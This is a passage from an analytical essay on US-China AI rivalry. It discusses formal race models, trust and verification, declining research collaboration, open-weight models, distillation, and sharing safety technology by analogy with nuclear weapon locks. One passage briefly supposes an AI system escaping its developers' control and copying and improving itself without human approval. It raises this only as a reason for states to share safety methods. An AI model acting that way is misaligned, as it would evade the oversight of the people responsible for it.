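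Kydd argued that states can rebuild trust with costly signals, which are gestures that an exploitative state would hesitate to make. A high cost is not enough, because an exploitative state may gain more from being trusted than a peaceful one. Suppose its rival's trust is worth 3 to an exploitative state, which can then race alone, and 2 to a peaceful state. If a gesture costs either kind of state 2.5, only the exploitative state would make it. If it costs a peaceful state 1 and an exploitative state 4, only the peaceful state would make it, so the rival can tell that the state is peaceful. Good signals therefore hurt mainly states with aggressive plans. Giving up forces that are useful for attack is one such signal, and Kydd explained the end of the Cold War partly through concessions of this kind. In 1988, for example, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces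 by half a million troops without asking for a matching cut.

Such a gesture is harder to find for AI. A government could halt a large training run, but its rival might not be able to confirm the halt, and engineers could resume the work later. Opening data centres to inspectors would be more convincing, because a state with a secret project would have the most to lose. However, inspections could also expose the commercial and military secrets of a state with no such project, so a peaceful government might refuse for good reasons.

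### Whether knowing a rival's capabilities makes a race safer

The best-known formal model of an AI race seems to contradict institutionalists, who expect better information to help rivals cooperate. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team earns 1 if its own AI works, 0 in a disaster and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is enmity. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster. When μ is low, teams can gain a lot by reducing safety.

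For two teams, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams cut corners on safety, and they win only against other weak teams. If both capabilities are public, even a strong team cuts corners when its rival is close behind. At full enmity, a leader ahead by 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster. But at an enmity of 0.5, a leader ahead by 0.5 takes every precaution, and the race can be safer when capabilities are public than when they are private.

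Armstrong and colleagues suggested reducing enmity by building trust between nations and sharing discoveries. In their model, reducing enmity never increases the risk. They also observed that secrecy can interfere with trust and so make agreements harder to reach. Keeping capabilities secret could therefore make an unrestrained race a little safer but harder to end by agreement.

Much of the danger from public information depends on the assumption that the top score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. They use "decisiveness" to mean how much a small lead affects the chance of winning. A state with a performance lead of 0.1 wins about 52 per cent of the time if decisiveness is 1, 65 per cent if it is 6 and 99 per cent if it is 50. In their main example, with enmity at 0.9, public information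 is safer when decisiveness is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. When luck matters a lot, cutting corners does little to improve a state's chances, so even close competitors stay careful.

Nobody knows how decisive an AI race would be. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states will treat a race as more decisive when they expect rapid progress and are confident they know how to achieve it. If so, information about capabilities is more likely to be dangerous late in a race than early in it.

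The historical cases in Emery-Xu and colleagues' paper show that ignorance of a rival's capabilities can be dangerous too. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that Moscow was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. An accurate count would have removed the main reason for hurrying. Emery-Xu and colleagues also suggest that the United States might have held back if Moscow had proved that its claims were true. This is hard to believe, since by their own account Washington sped up its satellite programme after Sputnik proved that the Soviets were ahead in space. The cases also illustrate the model rather than test it, because they were chosen to represent each combination of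 secrecy and distance.

The gap between competitors can matter as much as information. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models a competition between states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If hostility is only moderate, or the state that is behind is not very capable, it waits unless it catches up. If hostility is high and it is nearly as capable as the leader, it gambles on deploying early, and the shared risk falls if it draws level. An American policy of staying slightly ahead of a hostile China could therefore be riskier than parity. The model also allows for risk compensation, in which states use a safer technology more recklessly and lose some or all of the safety benefit.

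The strongest formal support for the institutionalists comes from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which models two firms that continually adjust how fast they develop AI. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that the results might also apply to the United States and China. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, on a scale where 1 is the fastest either firm can develop AI. Once the leading firm's capability passes the level that safety knowledge can handle, both firms face a risk of disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a rate β with its rival's.

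If the two firms start level with each other and with safety knowledge, both do better by keeping pace with safety knowledge than by racing when the effective hazard of disaster is at least (1 − g)(α − β). For example, if joint racing would raise profits by 10 per cent a year and g is 0.5, keeping pace gives up half of that growth, so it is worthwhile when the hazard is at least about 5 per cent a year. Even then the firms may race, because at intermediate levels of risk restraint and racing are both equilibria, as in an assurance game.

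Fudenberg and Koh then let firms hide new capabilities until they deploy them. As with slow detection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, this makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that speeds up in secret can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues reached a different result partly because in their model each team chooses its safety level only once. A team that learns it has a close rival can only take more risk, and cannot threaten to respond if the rival speeds up. Information about rivals therefore helps states cooperate when they can use it to enforce restraint, but may endanger them when they can use it only to decide how hard to race.

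A well-designed agreement might show whether a rival is complying without revealing how close it is to catching up. For example, inspectors could confirm that a banned type of weapon was absent and report nothing else. This would be harder if the agreement limited capability itself, because inspectors would then have to collect the information that makes a close race dangerous.

### Whether the language of a race causes distrust

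Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2018 that talking about AI as a race is dangerous even before a race exists. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) cites their point that powerful actors can be tempted to see AI as a race and neglect threats that require coordination. Xiao describes how this language might damage trust. If officials think one side's gain must be the other's loss, they interpret a rival's precautions as offensive moves and see colleagues who propose cooperation as giving up an advantage.

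In the assurance game, a state that wants its rival to hold back has no reason to announce that it intends to race, because the announcement makes the rival more likely to race too. So leaders who talk about winning are probably addressing voters, legislators and investors. He and Heeks report that critics of the "AI cold war" narrative similarly suspect technology firms of using it to resist regulation. But foreign governments hear the same speeches, and may lower their estimate of p even if the speaker meant them only for an audience at home.

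In *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, Babic and Wong (2026) argue that the word "race" is inaccurate. A race needs a prize that only one side can enjoy, but one country's use of an AI model does not stop another from using it, and anybody can run the models that the Chinese company DeepSeek releases. They think AI is closer to a stag hunt, another name for the assurance game, in which hunters can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. In their view, the stag represents avoiding dangerous mistakes and developing AI commercially to mutual benefit.

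The stag hunt comparison works well for medicine or software but less well for weapons, since better targeting software is worth more to an army if the opposing army lacks it. Even in a stag hunt, cooperation isn't guaranteed, because hunters who doubt that the others will help catch the stag settle for rabbits. Babic and Wong accept that cooperation requires trust and transparency. Their argument is more useful as a reply to people who think racing is the only rational choice than as a prediction that countries will cooperate.

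It is hard to show that race language causes distrust, because officials who already distrust China are more likely to talk about a race. Xiao proposes a plausible mechanism but does not measure how opinions changed. Beijing also has an interest in arguing that race language does harm. According to He and Heeks, it uses the phrase "cold war mentality" to criticise American limits on Chinese access to technology, so criticism of race language can also be a way to criticise export controls.

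### What survey experiments have found

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested how language about an AI rivalry affects people's views in a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults, published in 2019. They randomly gave respondents different arguments about an AI arms race with China, then asked about military investment and about cooperation. On average, Americans leaned towards both, and the arguments did little to change their views.

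Newer evidence covers both China and the United States but does not isolate the effect of a race. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, including 2,036 in China and 2,012 in the United States. Respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals that randomly favoured safety or innovation, government or company control, and national or international regulation. Across all seven countries, respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it favoured safety, but only about 3 points more likely if it favoured international regulation.

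That small preference for international regulation came from respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this with research on trade and the environment, where public preferences reflect a country's competitive position. Their result fits the idea that people in leading countries are reluctant to accept common rules, but it does not show that rivalry caused the reluctance, because the survey did not vary whether respondents read about a race. "International" regulation also need not mean an agreement with the other AI power. Across the seven countries combined, support for international regulation was stronger for military AI than for AI in the workplace or policing, the opposite of what one would expect if security concerns always made people less cooperative.

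Low trust in China can also coexist with faith in international rules. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed people in nine countries. Among Americans, average trust in China was 2.90 on a scale from 1 to 7. Average confidence in the international order was 5.09, based on statements such as the claim that international rules and cooperation help to secure peace. These averages do not show whether the same people held both views, but they suggest that the public may not consider trust in a rival necessary for cooperation. Officials, who have access to intelligence and would do the negotiating, may think differently.

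### Whether trust is the real obstacle

Distrust between the United States and China is older than the AI race. He and Heeks trace the shift in American policy to Barack Obama's "pivot to Asia" in 2011, and a US national security strategy called China a "strategic competitor" in 2017. They trace the phrase "AI cold war" to an October 2018 article in *Wired*. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House and RAND, 2025) also places the race within a wider strategic competition. Some of the hostility that people blame on the AI race would therefore probably exist without it.

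AI could still make this distrust more damaging, because a country could lose more by holding back while its rivals did not. A survey only about trust would not show this change. Researchers measuring AI's effect on cooperation would therefore need to ask officials both how much they trust a rival and what they think they would lose if it deceived them.

The other objection is that states cooperate out of self-interest. E-International Relations contrasts Kydd's view with that of Israeli politician Ehud Barak, who argued that leaders protect their states' interests and should look for agreements that respect both sides' interests. Some models of AI races support his view. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, racing stops being an equilibrium when the risk of disaster is high enough. When the risk is low and both firms want to race, more trust between them cannot stop them.

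Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a similar conclusion about a pause in developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human performance in almost all economically relevant work. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If states think a catastrophe would be harmful enough, each pauses out of self-interest. If they think the harm would be low, both race, especially when they are nearly level. Under some conditions, the leader pauses while the state behind it races. Trust determines the outcome only in the remaining case, where both prefer a mutual pause but each fears that the other will exploit it. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a pause.

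Trust cannot prevent a race, however, if states care only about relative power. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. A country that pauses alone always loses security, so both race. But the formula leaves out the harm from a disaster that affects both countries, which is the reason for restraint in the other models. Much of the disagreement about trust therefore depends on how bad and how likely governments think an AI disaster would be.

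Verification can reduce the need for trust. If inspections reveal cheating early, a state that held back can resume development before it falls far behind. If this raises the payoff for holding back alone from −4 to 1 and the other payoffs stay at their original values, the threshold falls from 86 to 50 per cent. This can happen even if the inspected state is no friendlier towards its rival. But a government that suspects inspectors of spying may refuse to let them in.

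American and Chinese negotiators may also disagree about whether trust has to come before cooperation. In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, Xiao (2026) writes that Western governments tend to think rules and transparency can gradually build trust, while China's diplomatic tradition more often treats trust as a precondition for cooperation. Xiao considers strategic trust over AI unrealistic at present, and proposes narrow cooperation that does not depend on it, such as exchanging information about system failures. In talks on anything more ambitious, an American official might offer inspections as a way to create trust, while a Chinese official might want evidence of trust before accepting them. Each could then reject the other's opening proposal even though both want an agreement.

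## What rivalry has done to shared AI research and models

American and Chinese scientists can write papers together even when their governments don't trust each other. Joint papers are therefore a fairly direct test of whether rivalry makes people share less, and they are easy to count because authors list their institutions. But some researchers who counted them concluded that collaboration between the two countries is weakening, while others concluded that it is holding up.

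### Decline or resilience

In *Science and Public Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.4 million AI publications from 2000 to 2025 and identified four phases in the collaboration network. Western countries led it until 2009, and China's rise gave it a second centre between 2010 and 2016. Collaboration peaked between 2017 and 2021, despite growing political strain, and the network has been dividing since 2022. China now publishes the most, but the United States still has more influence over the network's structure. Marina Zhang, the first author, told The Wire China (2026) that one cluster is forming around China and another around the United States. By her data, the two countries' partnership in AI peaked in 2019.

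The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, found the same turning point in a broader set of more than 7 million papers on 74 technologies it considers critical. *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* (2025), published on ASPI's commentary site, The Strategist, reports that nearly half of China's international collaborations involved American scientists in 2016, and slightly more than a quarter do now.

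Other counts suggest that collaboration between the US and China has been resilient. WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI* found that 141 of the 5,290 papers at NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conference, had authors from both countries in 2025, compared with 134 of 4,497 a year earlier. WIRED's reporter had an AI coding model search the author lists and checked as many results as he could by hand, so the figures are approximate.

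The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University found that joint American-Chinese AI papers rose by about 3 per cent in 2021. Japanese government analysts found that American-Chinese papers across all subjects fell by 5 per cent that year. The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025), using the observatory's data, reported more than 46,000 joint AI papers over a decade.

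### How collaboration can rise and fall at once

Most of this disagreement is about what to divide by. Suppose that American output grows slowly while Chinese output quadruples:

| | First year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| American papers | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Chinese papers | 400 | 1,600 |
| Joint papers | 60 | 90 |
| Joint papers as a share of American papers | 6.0% | 7.5% |
| Joint papers as a share of Chinese papers | 15.0% | 5.6% |
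| Collaboration intensity | 9.5% | 6.5% |

A journalist could truthfully report that joint papers had grown by half, or that their share of Chinese research had fallen by more than half. The last row uses ASPI's measure, which divides collaboration between countries A and B by the geometric average of their total outputs:

I = C / √(R_A × R_B)

Here C is the amount of joint work and R is each country's total research. ASPI also gives a joint paper less weight when it has authors from third countries. A shift towards larger international teams would therefore lower C even if the number of American-Chinese papers stayed the same.

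The NeurIPS figures follow the pattern in the table, with the number of joint papers rising by 5 per cent while their share of all papers fell from 3.0 to 2.7 per cent. A change that small could easily be due to chance, so WIRED reasonably called the level of collaboration fairly constant. Zhang's 2019 peak may also be compatible with the 2021 rise in ETO's data, because The Wire China reports that joint papers have been falling as a share, which can happen even as their number grows.

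Adjusting for growth does not explain the whole decline, however, because ASPI's figure for joint work fell after 2019 even without the adjustment. Joint work on AI seems to have held up better than work on the other critical technologies, at least until 2021, although governments regard AI as one of the most important areas of competition. If competition over a technology were the main reason scientists stopped sharing, joint work on AI should have been among the first to decline.

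### Two poles in the research network

Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, adjusted for size in a different way. They took nearly 2 million AI papers published between 1990 and 2021 and estimated how many joint papers each pair of countries would have if countries chose their partners at random. For each year they generated 500 random networks in which every country kept, on average, its real number of partner countries and joint papers. They then calculated

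z = (observed − expected) / standard deviation

A z above 2 means two countries work together much more than chance would predict, and a negative z means they work together less than chance would predict.

The number of joint American-Chinese papers kept growing, but the expected number grew faster, so z fell between 2000 and 2021. For example, if the expected number rose from 100 to 300 and the actual number from 80 to 160, joint papers would have doubled while the shortfall grew from 20 to 47 per cent. Gallo and colleagues found the same pattern in how often scientists in the two countries cite each other.

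Other countries are moving closer to the United States, China or both. Britain and Germany have grown closer to the United States and further from China. India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan have moved closer to China and further from the United States, which is surprising, since South Korea is an American ally and Taiwan depends on American support. France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel have grown closer to both. Ideas can therefore still travel between the United States and China through scientists in a third country, even if direct exchange declines.

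Two details in the results suggest that a new cold war does not explain this pattern. The gap between the United States and China began to widen in the 2000s, well before anybody wrote about an AI cold war. And the most productive countries are mostly diverging from one another, including the largest producers in the European Union, which have no comparable rivalry. Scientists in a big research country may just find more good partners at home. The analysis covers AI papers only up to 2021, so it cannot show the effects of fiercer competition since then.

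Another weakness of all size-adjusted measures is the assumption that a growing country's new scientists can find foreign partners as easily as its established ones did. If China adds thousands of scientists at universities with few contacts abroad, collaboration intensity falls even if nobody has ended a partnership. To separate withdrawal from growth, researchers have to follow individual scientists and compare those affected by the political conflict with those who were not.

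### What American investigations did to scientists

Two US government actions in 2018 made such a comparison possible. In August the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, asked universities to look into foreign influence and undisclosed foreign funding. In November the Justice Department launched the China Initiative against economic espionage. Many of its cases concerned academics who had failed to disclose Chinese ties or income while receiving federal grants. The department ended the programme in 2022.

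Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) studied the NIH investigations in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*. They compared 35,140 US-based life scientists who had published with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014 to 78,086 whose foreign co-authors were all in other countries. They used difference-in-differences, which measures how much more one group changed than the other. Citations fell for both groups after 2018 because newer papers have had less time to collect them. On a logarithmic scale, they fell by 0.87 for the comparison group and by 0.96 for the scientists with Chinese ties. The difference of 0.09, or roughly 9 per cent, is a first estimate of the investigations' effect on citations.

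After adjusting for earlier productivity and ethnicity, Jia and colleagues estimated that citations fell by 10.5 per cent. Biomedical publications fell by only about 2 per cent. The researchers could not tell whether citations fell because the affected scientists did weaker work or because other scientists became less willing to cite them.

The effect reached far beyond the people under investigation. By July 2021 the known cases involved 214 scientists, but citations fell at most institutions in the study, whether or not the press had reported an investigation there. Jia and colleagues also interviewed 12 scientists. Two had lost NIH funding for several years. Others said they could legally keep working with Chinese partners but feared that any paperwork mistake would attract scrutiny, and several changed their research topics.

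Geng, Wu and Chen (2025), in *The Displacement Effects of US-China Political Tensions*, used data on 29 innovative countries from 2016 to 2022 to study the China Initiative. They found that the initiative significantly reduced collaboration between the United States and China, even in medicine and health, which have no clear connection to national security. China's collaboration with some other advanced economies also declined, while collaboration within China and between China and non-Western countries grew rapidly. Rivalry may therefore change whom scientists share with more than how much they share in total. ASPI's data are consistent with this, showing stronger research ties between China and countries including Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Iran.

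Chinese scientists suffered as well. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Isolation?*, compared Chinese researchers who had worked closely with Americans with others who had worked closely with Europeans. After 2018, the first group's citations fell by 6 per cent and its publications in top journals by about 9 per cent, relative to the second. Aghion and colleagues roughly estimated that the loss of American collaborations reduced China's total publications by about 4 per cent and its publications in top journals by about 20 per cent. Even so, China's output in those journals kept rising.

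Evidence from fields closer to AI is similar. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares 6,926 scientists who had Chinese co-authors with 13,685 matched scientists who did not, across science, technology, engineering and mathematics. After tensions rose, those with Chinese ties received 17.5 per cent less federal funding each year. By the end of 2021, 92 per cent of them were still publishing, compared with 95 per cent of the others. The scientists who stopped were concentrated in engineering, computing, mathematics and physics. Many scientists moved to new topics, which protected some from losing funding, but not those in the most politically sensitive fields.

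These studies provide good evidence that political rivalry reduces scientific sharing, but much less evidence about competition over AI. American officials designed the 2018 policies to stop espionage and undisclosed funding, and would probably have had similar worries about China even if AI had made no progress.

### Pandemic, visas and the growth of Chinese science

The pandemic may have worsened these declines, but it cannot have started them. It closed borders and laboratories soon after the 2019 peak, whereas *Changes in co-publication patterns* (2022) finds that joint papers began to fall in 2019, before the pandemic. It also finds a larger drop between China and the United States than between China and Europe. Jia and colleagues found that the affected scientists also began to fall behind in 2019.

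Research takes years to reach print, so a programme that began in November 2018 should have had little effect on papers published in 2019. Perhaps some scientists removed a Chinese affiliation from work that was nearly finished. *Changes in co-publication patterns* reports a drop in authors who listed institutions in both countries. A single author with posts in both countries can make a paper count as international, so part of the measured decline could reflect a change in what scientists disclose, not a loss of collaboration.

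Alternatively, the damage may have begun before the policies. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) dates many of the effects to around 2016, when anti-Chinese rhetoric rose sharply during the American presidential campaign. After that year, ethnically Chinese students became 15 per cent less likely to enter American doctoral programmes. The change also affected ethnically Chinese people from third countries, whom no policy targeted. Applications and enrolments fell more in states that leaned Republican. Flynn and colleagues conclude that people stayed away because they perceived hostility.

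Visa policy probably contributed to the fall in enrolment, since the State Department shortened some visas for Chinese students in sensitive fields in 2018. But according to Flynn and colleagues, earlier research found no rise in student visa refusals that could explain the fall. Better universities in China do not fully explain it either, because many of the students went to other English-speaking countries instead of staying home.

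China's scientific growth probably explains much of the fall in the national collaboration shares. ASPI puts China's share of global research in its 74 technologies at 13 per cent in 2005 and nearly 40 per cent now. Growth on that scale almost automatically lowers collaboration intensity unless foreign ties grow just as fast. But it cannot easily explain why American scientists with Chinese co-authors did worse than similar colleagues with co-authors elsewhere. American policy and hostility probably explain that gap.

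China's government has also discouraged some sharing. Flynn and colleagues note that in March 2020 it stopped encouraging academics to publish in international journals. They found that scientists in China now cite American research less often, while American scientists, on average, cite Chinese research as much as before.

Flynn and colleagues found little or no loss of productivity among researchers in China who had relied on American science, as measured by their citations of American work. This seems to contradict Aghion and colleagues, but they studied a different kind of dependence, co-authorship with Americans. Scientists can keep reading American papers whatever the state of relations, but they can't easily replace an American co-author.

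By their accounts, the scientists mainly feared their own government, their university's lawyers or the next funding review, and distrust between colleagues was a minor concern. Mengye Ren, a computer scientist at New York University, told The Wire China that people worry about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university. Friendlier relations between laboratories would do little to ease that worry, but a clear official list of permitted activities might do more.

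If China and the US collaborate less, AI research may suffer. *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (AlShebli, Memon and colleagues, 2024) makes that argument from a dataset of more than 5 million AI papers. Some of the greater impact of joint research may arise because stronger scientists are more likely to find partners abroad, and their work would have attracted attention anyway.

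### A narrower agreement and a mistaken ban

The United States and China have had a science cooperation agreement since 1979. They renewed it in December 2024 in a narrower form. The Strategist reports that the Biden administration removed provisions that encouraged deeper ties between institutions outside government channels. New Zealand also narrowed its science agreement with China when renewing it in 2023, dropping nanotechnology and superconductors from the priority subjects and keeping health, food and environmental science.

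This outcome fits Keohane's view that regimes are easier to maintain than to create. Negotiating a first science agreement with Beijing in 2024 would have been much harder for an American administration than narrowing an existing one. But the agreement survived partly because it now commits the two countries to less. It also has limited effect on joint AI papers, because professors don't need an agreement between governments to write together, and this one doesn't protect them from investigation at home.

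The dispute over NeurIPS, an AI conference, shows how easily sanctions law can disrupt scientific exchange. On 23 March 2026 the organisers published that year's conference handbook, which linked to a US government database of sanctioned entities. According to The Wire China, the conference would not review or publish papers from those entities. The database lists dozens of Chinese organisations, including the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk.

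The China Association for Science and Technology, an influential state-backed body, accused the NeurIPS conference of politicising academic affairs (Tang, 2026, *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*). The association and the China Computer Federation withdrew travel funding and called for a boycott. Some Chinese scientists also refused invitations to help run the review process.

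The organisers reversed the rule after four days and apologised. NeurIPS (2026) explained that its foundation and lawyers had misunderstood each other, and that the link covered far more restrictions than the law required. It again welcomed papers from all institutions that comply with the narrower rules. Chinese institutions in general therefore faced no lasting ban, although the conference must still follow sanctions law.

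Even after the correction, the Chinese association refused to count papers at the 2026 conference when assessing scientists' work. A researcher who had helped to oversee NeurIPS reviews said that many of his peers had decided not to submit because they feared damaging their careers. The response was milder than a grim trigger, since it applied to only one year's conference, and milder than the boycott of German scientists after the First World War.

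Chinese organisations also had a reason not to forgive NeurIPS quickly, which was their growing share of its research. At the 2025 conference, China had overtaken the United States in papers presented, and Tsinghua University had replaced Google as the largest contributor. Scientists with that much influence in a field have less reason to accept rules that a foundation in San Diego can change by accident, and NeurIPS would lose a large part of its programme if they left. Some Chinese organisations approached the organisers of domestic conferences to discuss making those events more competitive, The Wire China reports.

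### Open models as sharing without an agreement

Companies share AI without joint projects by releasing open-weight models. They publish a model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anybody can download, run and modify it. Publishing the parameters does not reveal the training data or methods, so users may be unable to build the same model from scratch. But users do not need the developer's permission, and neither side has to trust the other.

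Chinese and American researchers already use each other's models widely. WIRED found that 106 papers with authors at Chinese institutions used Llama, a family of models from the American company Meta, at the 2025 NeurIPS conference. Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, appeared in 63 papers with American authors. The two groups of papers may overlap, but the combined counts suggest that Chinese and American scientists use each other's models at least about as often as they write papers together. Published ideas are shared even more widely. The transformer, a neural-network design that Google researchers made public, appeared in 292 papers with authors at Chinese institutions.

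Open release is closer to harmony than to cooperation, in Keohane's terms, because Meta and Alibaba did not change their plans to suit each other. It does not depend on promises, so a broken promise cannot end it, but a company can also stop releasing models without owing anyone an explanation.

Competition can encourage a company to release a model for free. Suppose a leading company earns 100 from selling access to its model and would lose 60 of that if anyone could download it, while a follower earns 10 and would lose 6. Each would gain 20 because outside developers would build products on its model and improve it. Overall, the follower would gain 14 from release, while the leader would lose 40. The follower may also welcome a free model pushing down the leader's prices. For a Chinese company short of advanced chips because of American controls, release also helps because customers run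 the model on their own hardware.

By the same reasoning, openness may not last. If the follower's sales grow to 50 and release would still cost it three-fifths of them, it would lose 30 to gain 20, and would do better to keep its next model closed. When one country's companies release many models, this may therefore reflect their position in the market more than the country's attitude to sharing. The releases could end just as those companies catch up, when their models would be most useful to others.

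Governments have different interests from companies. A state may want foreign developers to depend on its companies' models, but object if a rival's army can use them. The state cannot take a model back once people have downloaded it, so if the rival later breaks a promise, it can withhold only future models.

How much a rival gains from an open model depends on how far that model trails the best closed ones. The usual measure of this lag is how long an open model takes to match a closed model's score. The same gap in test scores can mean different lags, depending on how fast closed models improve. An open model 12 points behind is six months behind if closed models improve by 2 points a month, but three months behind if they improve by 4. Comparing release dates may understate the lag, because a company can use a closed model internally for months before selling it.

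The lag also matters for relative gains. An open model that trails the frontier offers the leading country little new, but it helps many countries that have nothing as good.

### Distillation and involuntary sharing

A company can lose some of its lead even if it never publishes its model's parameters, because other developers can distil the model. They send it a large number of questions, collect the answers and train their own model on them, which gives the new model some of the original's abilities. Distillation is an ordinary technique that developers also use to turn their own large models into cheaper ones. The dispute is over using it on a competitor's model without permission.

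In 2026 American companies accused Chinese competitors of doing this on an industrial scale. Outsiders have difficulty judging such accusations because the best evidence is in the accuser's records of who sent which questions, and the accuser has a commercial interest in the outcome. Similar answers from two models prove little on their own, because both models may have been trained on the same public text, including text generated by other AI models. Heavy use of a model also does not show how much of a competitor's progress came from it.

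If the accusations are correct, selling access to a closed model is a form of sharing that the seller cannot fully control. A Chinese developer that distilled a closed American model and released the result as an open one would be giving away something the American company had tried to sell. Part of what looks like Chinese openness would then come from American research.

Companies can make distillation harder by checking customers' identities, blocking suspicious accounts or showing less of how a model reached an answer. Each step also affects honest users, including scientists who need to send a model thousands of questions to study its behaviour. American companies would have reasons to take these steps against a domestic competitor too. The national rivalry adds a political risk, because officials may treat a Chinese company's conduct as evidence of what Beijing wants, even if the company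 acted only to save money.

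## Sharing safety technology with a rival

A government that objects to a rival copying its best AI models may still want the rival to have the methods that prevent accidents. If a Chinese or American system escapes its developers' control, the damage may spread beyond that country's borders. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of a technique that reliably keeps an AI system from copying and improving itself without human approval. The state that invented it would be safer if its rivals used it too, so it might share the technique without asking for anything in return.

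Sharing a safety method can still put a state at a relative disadvantage. Suppose the method is worth 4 to the United States, because fewer accidents abroad would affect it, and 6 to China, where the accidents would happen. By Grieco's formula, Washington shares the method if k, its sensitivity to the gap between the two gains, is below 2. If the method also makes Chinese AI more useful, and China's gain rises to 10, Washington shares it only if k is below 0.67. A state's willingness to share therefore depends heavily on whether it can make a rival's AI safer without also making it more capable.

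### Locks on nuclear weapons

States have faced this choice with nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, coded locks that stop anyone without the code from detonating a weapon. Both governments saw the benefit of preventing an accidental war. Bucknall and colleagues note that the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

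In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding asks why the United States shared nuclear safety technology with some rivals and withheld it from others. His explanation has more to do with the technology than with politics. An engineer can build a simple weapon lock after hearing how it works, but a complex lock is part of the weapon's inner workings, and installing it takes tacit knowledge, which people learn by working together and cannot fully write down. To pass on that knowledge, engineers from both countries have to discuss government secrets in detail. Ding argues that they can do this only if they have dealt with each other before.

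The recipient has to be confident too, because an army that puts a rival's locks on its own bombs must be sure that the rival has not kept a way to disable them.

Ding compared four cases:

| Recipient | Period | Safety technology | Earlier contact between engineers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–1963 | Simple | Little needed | Shared |
| China | 1990–1999 | Complex | Too little | Withheld |
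| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex | Too little | Withheld |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex | Extensive | Shared |

The comparison is meant to hold American motives roughly constant. The United States had reason to fear an accidental or unauthorised explosion in every case, so if motives decided who got help, all four countries should have received it. China and Russia are the most useful pair to compare because the periods overlap and both cases involve complex technology. Ding thinks the main difference is that American engineers had built much closer ties with the Russians than with the Chinese.

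RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives a similar account of China and Pakistan, where circumstances tended to favour sharing but a lack of earlier engagement hindered it. It also attributes the success with the Soviet Union to earlier engagement. That fits Ding's theory less well, since sharing simple locks should not have required such engagement.

### Whether Washington wanted to help China

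Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos, the American laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, from 1986 to 1997. His *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that American motives stayed the same.

Chinese specialists had already asked for these locks in the early 1980s. They let Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, walk through the tunnels of their nuclear test site at Lop Nur, and he took their request back to Washington. The Department of Energy refused, saying the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow the transfer.

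Contact grew anyway. Five Americans, three of whom had links to intelligence analysis, toured Lop Nur and other weapons sites in 1990. In October 1994 Hecker and four colleagues visited the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. The Chinese scientists were particularly interested in working together on weapons safety. Hecker's group had already concluded that China relied more on careful handling than on safe design. Chinese weapons apparently lacked "one-point safety", which means that an accidental detonation of the conventional explosive at any single point produces no significant nuclear yield.

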